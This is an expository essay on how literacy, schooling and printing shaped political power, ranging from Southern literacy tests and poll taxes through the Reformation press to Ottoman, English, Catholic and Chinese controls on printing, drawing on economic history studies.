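By then black men had the vote, and in 1876 at least three-quarters of those eligible in Louisiana and South Carolina used it. Between 1870 and 1910 eleven Southern states restricted voting by law, mainly through literacy tests and poll taxes, which citizens had to pay in order to vote. Georgia's literacy test required an applicant to read and write any paragraph of the state or federal constitution. A local registrar decided who passed, so the result could have little to do with literacy. Facing South (1982)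 describes how Virginia's registrars usually gave white applicants a form that listed the questions, while black applicants often received an almost blank sheet. A delegate to the state's 1902 convention had said openly that he did not expect white officials to apply the test to black men "with any degree of friendship".

*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) measured the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests. Naidu paired neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar land and labour markets, and compared how they changed as their states adopted the laws at different times. Each additional poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 12 per cent in presidential elections and by 20 to 22 per cent in elections for governor. When Naidu repeated the comparison with neighbouring counties in the same state, pretending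 that the law applied to only one of them, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was the cause.

Many states had both laws, so their effects are hard to separate. Naidu's separate estimates are unstable, but in them the poll tax accounts for the lower turnout. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970*, reach a similar conclusion from a century of statewide elections across the country. In the South, turnout was about 18 percentage points lower under a poll tax, a fee of a dollar or two payable months in advance, and about 8 points lower under a literacy test. Literacy tests elsewhere made almost no difference. Gray and Jenkins call these results suggestive, since states did not adopt the laws at random. They also think the Southern tests may have excluded mainly uneducated whites, because other laws had already removed so many black voters.

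Naidu found that disenfranchisement also reduced the number of teachers per black child by 10 to 23 per cent, with no significant change for white children. Children with fewer teachers were presumably less likely to pass a reading test as adults, so the restriction would have helped to sustain itself. The result for black schools is weaker when Naidu accounts for the secret ballot, which spread in the same decades. The secret ballot made voting harder for people who could not read because it replaced ballots printed by the parties, often in recognisable colours.

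Landowners gained most. The value of farmland rose by about 3.5 per cent per acre, even though the black population fell by about 4 per cent as people moved away. Using an economic model, Naidu estimates that black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income and that landowners gained 12 per cent. These figures are less certain than the turnout results, because when the comparison includes counties away from the borders, the effect on land values is about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

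### Why states began to teach everyone

Southern landowners gained from keeping people unschooled, which makes it puzzling that so many rulers later paid to teach the whole population. The usual explanation is that schools empower people, and that reformers and voters demanded them. This fits Southern Republicans after the Civil War fairly well. They raised property taxes to build public schools because former slaves needed skills and Congress was not going to give them land. They also expected educated black voters to support their party.

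The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks most governments had a different motive for schooling the poor, which was to teach them obedience. *Education or Indoctrination?* argues that mass violence made national elites anxious about the moral character of the poor, and doubtful that repression or concessions alone would keep order. Schools offered a longer-term remedy. Chile, for example, passed its first general law on primary schooling in 1860, a year after a civil war. According to UC San Diego Today's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, politicians expected children to learn much of their respect for authority from school routines, such as sitting still, keeping to a timetable and marching silently from the classroom to their break.

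This idea dates back at least to the fifteenth century BCE, when the Egyptian king Thutmose III used scribal education to "Egyptianize" conquered foreign rulers. Later efforts differed in how many pupils they taught.

Politicians' statements are only moderately good evidence of why they acted. A reformer who wanted money for schools from a frightened king would promise him order, whatever the reformer's own reasons were. New schools after a revolt could also be a concession to the rebels. The curriculum is better evidence, because a government that wanted to empower peasants would not design their schooling to keep them in their villages. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey*, quotes a passage about Prussia, where the king worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. His advisers recommended separate compulsory curriculums, so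 that what children learned in a village school would be useless for getting a job in town.

The theory fits the United States less well. Another review of the book, in Education Next (2025), objects that most of the data comes from Europe and Latin America and that the American examples look selective. Paglayan quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as a guarantee of "peace and order" but leaves out his claim that they would make citizens vigilant. The review also questions whether Douglass, the socialist Eugene Debs and the social reformer Jane Addams, who all campaigned for public schools, were fooled.

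The evidence from the South also fits poorly with the idea that schooling reliably produced obedience. If it did, landowners who feared black political power should have built more black schools, but they let those schools decline. Perhaps they saw no need to pay for schools when they could rely on violence, voting laws and labour laws. They also could not cut black schooling as far as they might have liked. North Carolina's school superintendent warned in 1910 that the best black workers would leave the state if it took away the little schooling they had. Black parents who had no vote still had some influence, because landowners needed their labour and the parents could move away.

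Rulers may therefore build schools for control, but pupils may still learn things that the rulers did not intend. For example, a Prussian village child who could read the catechism could in principle also read a pamphlet.

### Reading without school among the Vai

Reading and schooling usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them changes people. Scribner and Cole found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a syllabic script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned without schools or professional teachers.

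Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. Some tasks, such as sorting objects and reasoning from verbal statements, resembled those that Olson and others had used to argue that literacy produces abstract thought. People with more years of formal schooling did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read. The earlier studies had compared schoolchildren with unschooled children, so they had probably measured the effect of school.

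The researchers then looked at what Vai readers used the script for, which was mostly writing letters. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much more complete explanations than those who could not, both face to face and in a dictated letter. The script has no spaces, so readers also have to work out where words begin and end. Advanced readers were better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time. Each gain was closely tied to something readers regularly practised.

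Sorting and reasoning tests resemble schoolwork, so they may favour people who have been to school. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's laboratory, describes the group's own scepticism about such tests. The Vai also used their script for few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected broader effects where people read and write in more varied ways. But the results are hard to reconcile with the belief, common among educational planners in the 1960s and 1970s, that teaching adults to read would by itself transform how they think.

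Vai readers had high status. They recorded who had given what at funerals, kept business ledgers and, in at least one case, wrote the constitution of a Muslim association. Scribner and Cole did not test whether reading was the source of that status. A man with relatives and trading partners in other towns had more reason to learn because he had more letters to write, and his neighbours may have respected him before he learned.

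## Cheap printed copies and the Church's loss to secular rulers

When scribes copied every book by hand, even people who could read had few books. A scribe's hundredth copy of a text took as long as the first. With printing, much of the work came before the first copy, because someone had to pick out the metal letters one by one and lock them into pages. After that, each extra copy needed only paper, ink and a little labour at the press.

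*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) studies how printers' costs and rivalries affected what they published. One of its examples is the Ripoli press in Italy, which in 1483 spent 3 florins to typeset every 20 pages of Plato's dialogues. A good scribe charged 1 florin to copy 20 pages. The typesetting therefore cost as much as three handwritten copies, and the press printed almost 1,000 copies from it.

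The table uses invented figures in the same proportion. A scribe charges 100 coins for each copy of a short book. A printer pays 300 coins to set the book in type, plus 2 coins per copy for paper, ink and labour.

| Copies printed | Setting the type | Paper, ink and labour | Total cost | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2.3 |

The low unit cost helps a printer only if he can sell the copies. If he prices the book at 5 coins, he has to sell 460 of the 1,000 to cover his costs, and if he sells only 300 he loses 800 coins. He must also pay for his equipment, and in the mid-1500s a complete set cost between four and ten years of a skilled worker's wages.

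The historian Andrew Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation* (2017), writes that most early printers went bankrupt because they printed too many copies of the same few texts. The survivors came to depend on large institutions, above all the Catholic Church. About half of the books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books and devotional works. The Church also ordered indulgences, the certificates it gave to donors to shorten their time in purgatory. These were the best orders a printer could get, because each certificate was a single sheet and one customer paid for them all in cash.

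Readers gained from lower prices. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a summary for the LSE, Dittmar and Seabold report that prices kept falling by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, and fell by a quarter when another printing firm opened in a city. Competition was local because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a craftsman earned in 30 days. Reprinting a text in the next city was often cheaper than sending copies there.

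### Luther's pamphlets

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at the small university of Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated 95 theses against the sale of indulgences. Printers in several cities soon reproduced them. In the next three years he published 65 original works, many in German and about half less than eight pages long, which printers could sell quickly. A printer who received a single copy could reset the text and have his own edition on sale in two days. By April 1521 printers had produced 615 editions of Luther's writings. Wittenberg's printers, who had averaged eight books a year before 1517, averaged ninety a year over the next three decades.

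Few of these printers had criticized the Church. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig had printed the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, and in 1518 he printed the first Catholic attack on him. A year later he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg with good type, because Luther's works were profitable. The Church had been the printers' best customer, but it could not control them once they found a larger market.

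Most Germans could not read the pamphlets, but priests and educated townspeople read them and then preached or talked about the ideas. The pamphlets were also short enough to read aloud in public, and pedlars called out the titles of illustrated sheets to attract buyers. A city council might then appoint reforming clergy, end the old priests' privileges and take over Church property, either under pressure from preachers and their congregations or for its own reasons. Fifty of the 65 self-governing imperial cities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered the German lands, accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

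This sequence makes it plausible that the press helped the Reformation, but the same cities might have turned Protestant anyway. Cologne, one of the largest printing centres in Germany, stayed Catholic.

### Distance from Mainz

In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) estimates that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by 29 percentage points or more. Rubin uses distance from Mainz as the instrumental variable. Distance affected which cities had early presses because Gutenberg's apprentices and partners kept the method of casting metal type secret.

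In a 2012 version of the paper, the estimated effect of having a press depends heavily on the instrument. In the raw data, cities with presses were slightly less likely to become Protestant. When Rubin controls for size, location, bishops, universities and similar characteristics, having a press raises the probability by 11 percentage points in 1600 and has no clear effect in 1530. With the instrument, the effect is 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. Rubin argues that simpler comparisons hide the effect because places where the Church was strong both attracted printers and resisted reform. The decline after 1530 makes sense if early access to pamphlets helped cities convert, while princes, wars and the Catholic revival had more influence on whether they stayed Protestant.

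Distance from Mainz is a valid instrument only if it had no effect on a city's religion except through the city's presses. Rubin controls for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other early centre of reform. He also finds that cities near Mainz were no more likely than others to have a bishop or to govern themselves, and had grown no faster in the fifteenth century.

The assumption could still be wrong. Mainz was the seat of Archbishop Albert, whose family had bought him the office with loans secured on future sales of indulgences. If his agents sold more indulgences nearby, people there may have resented the Church more, whether or not their city had a press. Nearby cities also shared trade routes and travelling preachers. The result for 1600 also depends on the statistical method, since an alternative model gives a negative effect that is not statistically significant. The estimates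 for 1530 and 1560 are therefore better evidence of the press's effect than the one for 1600, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Rival printers and the city council's business

Rubin's comparison treats a city with one printer the same as a city with six. Dittmar and Seabold find that the number of printers mattered. Close to 40 per cent of printing cities had a single firm, and in cities with several firms, the owners often agreed not to compete.

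To measure the spread of Protestant ideas, Dittmar and Seabold trained a computer model on the long descriptive book titles of 459 authors whose religion is known. The model identified an author's side correctly 86 per cent of the time, and they used it to classify the rest. More Protestant works appeared in cities where several printers had been competing just before Luther's theses. Cities with more Protestant printing were also more likely to pass laws that reformed worship, set up public schools and provided for the poor.

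Part of the explanation may be that some printers risked losing official work if they published Luther. City councils were at first hostile to reform, and they usually gave their official printing to one firm. A printer with no rivals could lose that work to a newcomer, whereas a firm that had never had the council's business could publish Luther without that risk. Few printers let their own beliefs limit what they published. All five main firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant works, including one owned by a committed Catholic, and a printer in Erfurt published both Luther and the papal document condemning him.

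Dittmar and Seabold use the deaths of printers to rule out the possibility that competition was stronger in cities already open to new ideas. These deaths broke up cartels and let new firms in. A printer's death in 1515 is unlikely to have been related to his neighbours' views on indulgences. The results held, which suggests that the structure of the trade affected what people could read.

### Johns, Eisenstein and the counterfeit title pages

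Pettegree complains that the affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated", and his account of Wittenberg lends some support to Adrian Johns, who denied that printing had any power to preserve texts independently of the people who used it. The painter Lucas Cranach designed title pages for the Wittenberg printers, with a single woodcut framing Luther's name and the name of the town, which let buyers recognise genuine Wittenberg editions on a bookstall. Printers elsewhere copied the design, and a researcher has found a remarkable number of these counterfeits. Readers who wanted Luther's actual words had to know which printers to trust, because printing did not itself guarantee that a text was accurate.

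Eisenstein answered Johns in a 2002 debate in the *American Historical Review* by comparing print with copying by hand. Every scribe added mistakes of his own, whereas a bad printed edition put the same mistakes in front of hundreds of readers, who could write to one another about them and ask for a correction. Both historians can be right, because printed copies may be more uniform than manuscripts and still be unreliable.

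The number of copies probably mattered more than their accuracy for the balance of power in Germany. A pamphlet full of misprints could still turn a congregation against its bishop. Johns found that scribes kept working for more than a century after Gutenberg, but Rubin similarly argues that they could not reproduce a text nearly as fast as a press, and the reformers needed speed. The evidence on competition favours Johns, however, since cities with the same machines printed different things under different commercial conditions.

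### Ports, merchants and professors

Cities with presses also attracted people. Dittmar finds that European cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. The cities with presses had grown no faster in the century before. Dittmar measures growth by population because wage records survive for only a few cities, and because people moved to towns where they expected to earn more. On this estimate, printing accounted for 18 per cent of city growth in the sixteenth century.

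Most of the advantage went to ports. Elsewhere, the effect of a press was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes this to merchants in long-distance trade, who had the most use for printed manuals of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping. In Germany, printing cities grew barely faster than others. Rubin's sample also shows no relation between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century. This is a problem for Dittmar, who also uses distance from Mainz as an instrument. If distance determined which cities got a press, and a press made a city grow, cities near Mainz should have grown faster.

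University professors gained too. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. Salaries rose sharply after printing spread, most of all in scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, according to the LSE summary. Printing gave scholars a larger audience, and universities and governments competed to hire those with a reputation.

Growing ports and better-paid professors are evidence that printing created wealth, but we can learn little from them about political power. The most useful evidence about political power comes from the property the Church lost.

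### A market for legitimacy

*Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) treats the Reformation as the arrival of a competitor in two markets. In one, believers pay a church for salvation. In the other, rulers give it land, tax exemptions, protection and a share of political power in return for legitimacy, meaning its public endorsement of their right to rule. Before 1517 the Catholic Church was the only supplier in Western Europe, and its endorsement was valuable. When the pope excommunicated Emperor Henry IV in the eleventh century, Henry stood barefoot in the snow at Canossa to be readmitted. By the early sixteenth century the Church controlled about a third of the farmland in the duchy of Württemberg.

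The reformers weakened the Church's bargaining position. By attacking its theology and drawing away believers, they made its endorsement less useful to rulers. They also gave princes another church to bargain with. Luther taught that people were saved by faith alone, so they did not need monks to pray for them, and his church could manage with fewer clergy and less land. The Catholic Church could not easily offer the same terms, because that would have meant changing its doctrine.

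Protestant clergy first proposed that the monasteries' wealth go to pastors, schools and poor relief, with rulers keeping only what was left over. But the clergy needed the princes to protect them from the emperor. Theologians advising the Schmalkaldic League, a military alliance of Protestant rulers, drafted an agreement that reserved the confiscated land for church purposes. The rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected it, and the League never adopted it. Other theologians wrote legal opinions defending the seizures.

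### Monasteries, careers and palaces

Cantoni and colleagues traced 3,094 monasteries and convents. By 1600, the number still open had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose lords became Protestant, but by much less around towns with Catholic lords. In 16 of 18 Protestant territories, they found evidence that the ruler had enriched himself. The ruler of Hesse kept about 40 per cent of the monasteries' wealth, which by 1565 supplied a seventh of his state's revenue. In East Frisia, Count Enno II turned one monastery into a summer residence and another into a house for his brother. In the Electorate of Saxony, where Luther lived, monastic property instead went into a common fund that supported orphans and the poor.

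As wealth moved from the Church to secular rulers, fewer university graduates took Church jobs. Before the Reformation, about 57 per cent of graduates took a first job in the Church. Cantoni and colleagues find that this share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more among graduates of Protestant universities than among graduates of Catholic ones. Theology fell to less than 2 per cent of degrees at Protestant universities. The share of graduates taking jobs in administration rose by about 5 points from a base of 10 per cent, but this result is not statistically significant. The database gives careers for only about a third of the students, and the rest may have done different work.

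The third body of evidence covers new buildings in more than 2,000 German towns. Before 1517, most major projects were churches and monasteries. By the end of the century, Protestant towns were starting nearly twice as many secular buildings as religious ones, while Catholic towns were starting roughly equal numbers of each. The increase in secular building came from palaces and administrative buildings such as courts, town halls and customs houses. Construction of hospitals, schools and barracks did not rise similarly, so the princes were not simply taking over the Church's charitable work or preparing for war. Catholic towns close to Protestant ones built much as Protestant towns did, as we would expect if a Catholic lord could bargain harder with the Church when Protestantism was a nearby alternative.

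Cantoni and colleagues found no comparable shift to private secular uses, such as mills and breweries. This is the most important result for the question of who gained, because it suggests that the property went from one powerful institution to another. However, the town histories behind the data list notable buildings, so they would probably not record a merchant who enlarged his house or bought better looms. The researchers acknowledge that private business may have benefited in ways they did not measure.

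Princes chose their religion, so some may have converted because they already wanted Church land. Cantoni and colleagues examine three territories where the timing of conversion depended on a change of ruler. In the Duchy of Saxony, Duke George, a firm Catholic, tried to keep the duchy from his Protestant brother Henry, but he died in 1539 before he could complete the legal steps. Monasteries then closed much faster and building shifted away from churches, though economic conditions in the duchy had not suddenly changed that year. The case does not rule out greed as a motive, but greed is consistent with the theory, which assumes that rulers wanted Church property and lacked an acceptable excuse for taking it.

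The evidence that printing enriched secular rulers is weaker than the evidence that printing spread the Reformation or that the Reformation enriched those rulers. Rubin studies presses and the religion of cities, while Cantoni and colleagues study religion and the wealth of territorial lords. Neither tests whether lords with more presses in their territory gained more. Catholic rulers also took Church property, including Emperor Charles V, who acquired the lands of the bishop of Utrecht. Printing probably helped to break the Church's monopoly, and the princes, who had armies and officials, were in the best position to profit.

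### The peasants in 1525

German peasants used the press as well. Between 1524 and 1526 they rose against their lords across most of Germany. Their best-known programme, the Twelve Articles of March 1525, demanded an end to serfdom and the right of each community to choose its own pastor. Printers in many towns reprinted it within weeks. The princes' armies crushed the revolts and killed tens of thousands of people. Luther at first rejected the peasants' demands but urged the lords to settle peacefully. During the fighting, he published a pamphlet calling on the lords to strike the rebels down.

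Villagers could learn from a printed sheet what people a hundred miles away were demanding, but they still faced cavalry and artillery and could not pay soldiers of their own for long. Their defeat suggests that access to a cognitive tool did not make up for a lack of money and weapons. It is weak evidence about the press itself, because they would very likely have lost without printing too.

Many ordinary people wanted the monasteries closed. In a popular declaration from the 1520s, which Cantoni and colleagues quote, people complained that monasteries were gathering up "all the goods of the world" and resolved to close them. Many did close, but the land went to the lords. The exiled Duke Ulrich of Württemberg tried to use the peasants' revolt to recover his duchy and failed. He returned in 1534 with the help of another prince, Philip of Hesse, and by 1535 had taken a third of the duchy's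 farmland from the monasteries.

### German books and German schools

The wider public gained more from what it could now read. In the decade before the Reformation, only a third of the works printed in the Empire were in German or another everyday language, and most of the rest were in Latin, which few people knew. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) compares cities that became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic. In the first decade after 1517, Protestant cities' output of religious works in everyday language rose by 50 per cent relative to that of Catholic cities. Their output of non-religious works rose by 26 per cent over the first three decades, again relative to Catholic cities.

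Catholic cities partly caught up. By the 1560s and 1570s they were printing about 50% more in everyday language than before the Reformation, on religious and other subjects alike. Latin output followed the same course in Protestant and Catholic cities, so Protestant cities had not simply become better places to print. The effect was also larger where people spoke a dialect close to Wittenberg's. Luther's German Bible and pamphlets had given writers and printers a shared written language, which was easier to adopt where it resembled local speech.

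Luther also pressed rulers to provide schools that taught in German, so that ordinary people could read the Bible. Such schools had been rare both in the cities that became Protestant and in those that stayed Catholic. About two decades after the Reformation began, their number was rising strongly in the Protestant cities compared with the Catholic ones. A few poor men had already used cheap books to rise far in society. Dittmar describes Thomas Platter, who wandered Europe without money, began formal schooling at 18 and worked as a rope maker in Zürich to pay for his books. He taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer.

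Most pupils of the new schools had no such career, but they could now read a contract or a hymn for themselves. The authorities could still decide what the schools taught. The historian Gerald Strauss, quoted by Cantoni and colleagues, observed that the compulsory schooling laws passed after the Reformation put all educational institutions under the supervision of princes and magistrates.

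## How rulers licensed, censored or kept out the press

The German princes benefited from a press they had neither planned nor controlled. Other rulers had less reason to expect the same, because printers could attack kings as well as popes. A worried ruler could keep the press out, license a few trusted printers, ban particular books, or print for his own purposes. Most governments combined these methods, but the Ottoman Empire, England, the Catholic Church and China each relied mainly on a different one.

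### A sultan's taxes and his preachers

Istanbul had no officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the delay to the sultan's interest in tax revenue. A ruler collects more tax when his subjects believe he has a right to rule, because fewer of them resist or evade the collector. Religious scholars encouraged this belief by delivering the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. Their legal opinions could also raise his taxes directly. The sixteenth-century chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud, for example, said that the tithe did not have to be a tenth of the crop and could be as much as half.

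The scholars' authority depended on teaching by word of mouth. A student had to read a text aloud to his teacher and convince him that he understood it before he could pass it on. With cheap printed books, people could learn without a scholar. Printing would therefore have made the empire's preachers less influential, and the sultan had to weigh this against the wealth it would have brought the empire.

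The table uses invented figures for three rulers. Without printing, each ruler collects 20 per cent of an output of 1,000.

| Policy | Output | Ruler who depends heavily on religious scholars | Ruler who also has other supporters | Ruler who hardly needs the scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No printing | 1,000 | 20% = 200 | 20% = 200 | 20% = 200 |
| Non-religious books only | 1,100 | 18% = 198 | 19% = 209 | 20% = 220 |
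| Free printing | 1,200 | 14% = 168 | 16% = 192 | 19% = 228 |

A ruler who depends heavily on the scholars does best to ban printing. One with other supporters licenses non-religious books, and one who hardly needs the scholars leaves printers alone.

In the paper's notation, the ruler's revenue is β₀S₀θe^(γθ). S₀ is output without the new tool, and β₀ is the share he collects before allowing for the tool's effect on his legitimacy. θ is how productively people may use the tool, from 1 for a complete ban to θ* for free use, and γ is negative if the tool damages his legitimacy. Revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive. The ruler therefore allows free use if γ is above −1/θ*, bans the tool if γ is below −1, and in between permits uses up to θ = −1/γ. If free printing would raise output by a fifth, θ* is 1.2, and partial permission maximizes revenue only when γ is between −1 and about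 −0.83. Enforcement costs make restrictions less attractive.

Coşgel and colleagues argue that European kings depended less on religious approval than the sultans did, because the papacy had been losing power over kings since the late thirteenth century and universities had ended the Church's monopoly on producing books. The sultans' position changed later. By the eighteenth century a few families held many of the highest religious posts, and religious scholars had lost much of their standing with ordinary people. The sultans increasingly relied on provincial notables to collect taxes. The notables' influence came from local ties and services, which printing did not threaten.

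The best support for the theory is a comparison with guns. The Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using firearms within a few decades of the Ottomans' first encounter with them in the 1380s. Firearms brought in revenue through conquest and helped soldiers collect taxes, so the sultan faced no trade-off. A general dislike of foreign inventions cannot explain why the Ottomans adopted guns but not the press. But nobody has measured how much legitimacy a sultan would have lost by allowing the press, and Coşgel and colleagues built their model to explain an outcome they already knew.

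### The missing decree

The evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing is weak. Many historians have written that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s on pain of death and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. According to Blair's *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced this story to a French book of 1584 by the traveller André Thevet, who offered no proof and was unreliable in other respects. Schwartz found two genuine decrees. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the other authorised the Istanbul press in 1727.

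According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz also objects to the usual question of why the Ottomans did not print, because it treats Europe's experience as the standard.

Circumstantial evidence also casts doubt on the ban. Leber notes in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that in 1483, the year Thevet gave for the ban, Bayezid received a printed Italian geography as a gift. Ten years later, Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in his capital and praised him in the closing note of their first book. Jewish printers published more than 460 titles in the empire during the sixteenth century, and an Armenian printer set up a press in 1567.

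Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decree may not be authentic. In a companion paper, *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011), they infer a ban from the absence of printed books. This is circular, because the ban is supposed to explain that absence. Their better argument is that the 1727 permission promised printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, which suggests an earlier restriction of some kind.

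*The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) collects other reports that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. Two come from European travellers, and Leber suspects that such visitors were trying to explain an absence that puzzled them. According to a letter of 1634, which is harder to dismiss, the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman wanted to print a text in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, but planned to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want it" in Arabic type. He may have meant a law, a custom or the likely reaction of his neighbours. An informal restriction on Arabic type therefore seems more likely than a decree threatening death.

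### Too few buyers

Weak demand could also explain the delay. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed Arabic editions of scientific works, partly for Ottoman readers. An eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies of Avicenna's medical textbook and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller fail to sell the printed Avicenna even though it cost much less than a handwritten copy. But foreign printers often made mistakes in Arabic, so buyers may have objected to these editions rather than to printing itself.

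İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert from Christianity to Islam, ran a press in Istanbul with the government's support but published only 17 books before he died. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the Ottoman Empire to the nineteenth century.

Müteferrika could not print books on Islamic law, theology or the interpretation of the Qur'an. Leber notes that the main demand in the city's Jewish and Armenian communities was for religious books, and European printers had also depended on such books. The restriction may therefore help explain the weak demand, because a printer who cannot publish the books most people want will struggle to stay in business. Coşgel and colleagues note that publishing grew quickly in the nineteenth century, after the government lifted the ban on religious subjects in 1802.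 This suggests that weak demand was not the whole explanation, though by then the state was also ordering schoolbooks and newspapers.

Not all religious scholars opposed printing. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds them working as editors, checkers and directors. Three judges checked the accuracy of Müteferrika's books, and the people who revived the press after his death were mainly senior scholars. This suggests that the model is too simple, because in it religious scholars can only lose from printing, when in fact some made careers in it. The evidence is too late, however, to show what scholars thought in 1500.

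### The Stationers' Company

English monarchs allowed printing and gave printers a reason to police one another. In 1557 Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. With a few exceptions, only its members could print. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to publish it, and the Company's officers could search workshops and seize illegal books.

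Suppose an unlicensed printer produces a cheap edition of a popular psalm book. The member who owns the title loses sales, so he has reason to report the workshop. When the officers search it, they may also find a pamphlet against the bishops. This arrangement gave the Crown inspectors it did not have to pay and protected the leading booksellers from competition. Church or state officials still had to approve most texts before publication.

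The system depended on a government strong enough to support it. When Parliament abolished the royal court of Star Chamber in 1641, control collapsed and London printers produced large numbers of political pamphlets. Parliament soon wanted its own censorship and restored licensing in 1643. An act of 1662 limited master printers to 20 and confined printing almost entirely to London and the two university towns.

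Parliament let that act lapse for good in 1695. Many of the objections to it were commercial. The philosopher John Locke, for example, complained that the Company's monopoly made good editions of Latin authors scarce and expensive. Once the act lapsed, authors no longer needed approval before publication, and printers could open shops in provincial towns. London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute a printer for seditious libel after a book appeared, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers.

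The booksellers had lost their legal protection and asked Parliament for a replacement. The copyright act that came into force in 1710 gave authors of new books the exclusive right to print them for 14 years, and another 14 if the author was still alive. Owners of existing titles received 21 years. People outside the Stationers' Company could now hold the right, and the contents no longer needed the state's approval.

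Most authors sold their rights to booksellers, so the leading London firms kept much of the income. These firms also claimed that an older, permanent right still existed alongside the new one, which the House of Lords did not finally reject until 1774. After licensing ended, the government therefore lost power over content much faster than the large booksellers lost profits.

### The Index and Italian scholars

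The Catholic Church could not choose who owned a press in every city, so it concentrated on banning books. It issued its first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) estimates how this censorship affected learning. Blasutto and de la Croix identified scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked whether the Church had banned any of those works.

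The table gives the median number of publications per published scholar, including later editions.

| Period | Italy | Spain and Portugal | France | Great Britain and Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 32 | 20 | 15 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 47 | 83 | 77 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 33 | 87 | 146 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 15 | 61 | 210 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 6 | 62 | 137 |

Italy's decline began at about the time of the Index, but wars, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic also harmed the country, so the timing alone does not show how much of the decline censorship caused. France was also Catholic, and its figures fell much less.

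Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors takes ideas from the books left by the last one. Printers choose between books that conform to Church teaching and non-conformist books that challenge it. When the Church removes some of the non-conformist books, later authors have fewer good ones to build on, and more of them turn to safe subjects. In the simulation, banning 18 per cent of non-conformist books reduces the share of non-conformist authors from 52 to 29 per cent.

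They conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher. Logarithms give less weight to a few very prolific authors, so this does not mean 43 per cent more books. About half the effect came from talented people moving to safe subjects and half from the loss of the banned books. If Italian incomes had not fallen, the same measure would have been only 12 per cent higher.

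These figures depend on the model's accuracy, because nobody can observe an uncensored Italy. In the sixteenth century, censored authors were on average much more widely published than uncensored authors, and this difference later shrank. This pattern fits the model well, as we would expect it if the best scholars learned to avoid forbidden topics, but Blasutto and de la Croix acknowledge that the Church may also have changed its policy.

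### Printing for the examinations

A government can also use printing to strengthen its own administration. Ottoman officials may have tried this before they approved Müteferrika's press. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed poll-tax receipts from the 1690s. Either the government ordered them after a tax reform in 1691, or forgers made them to cheat the government.

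Chinese governments had printed on a far larger scale many centuries earlier. A carver pasted a handwritten page face down on a wooden block and cut away the wood around the characters. The printer needed no press or metal type. He could make a few dozen copies, store the blocks and print more when customers asked, so he did not have to print a thousand copies at once and hope they sold.

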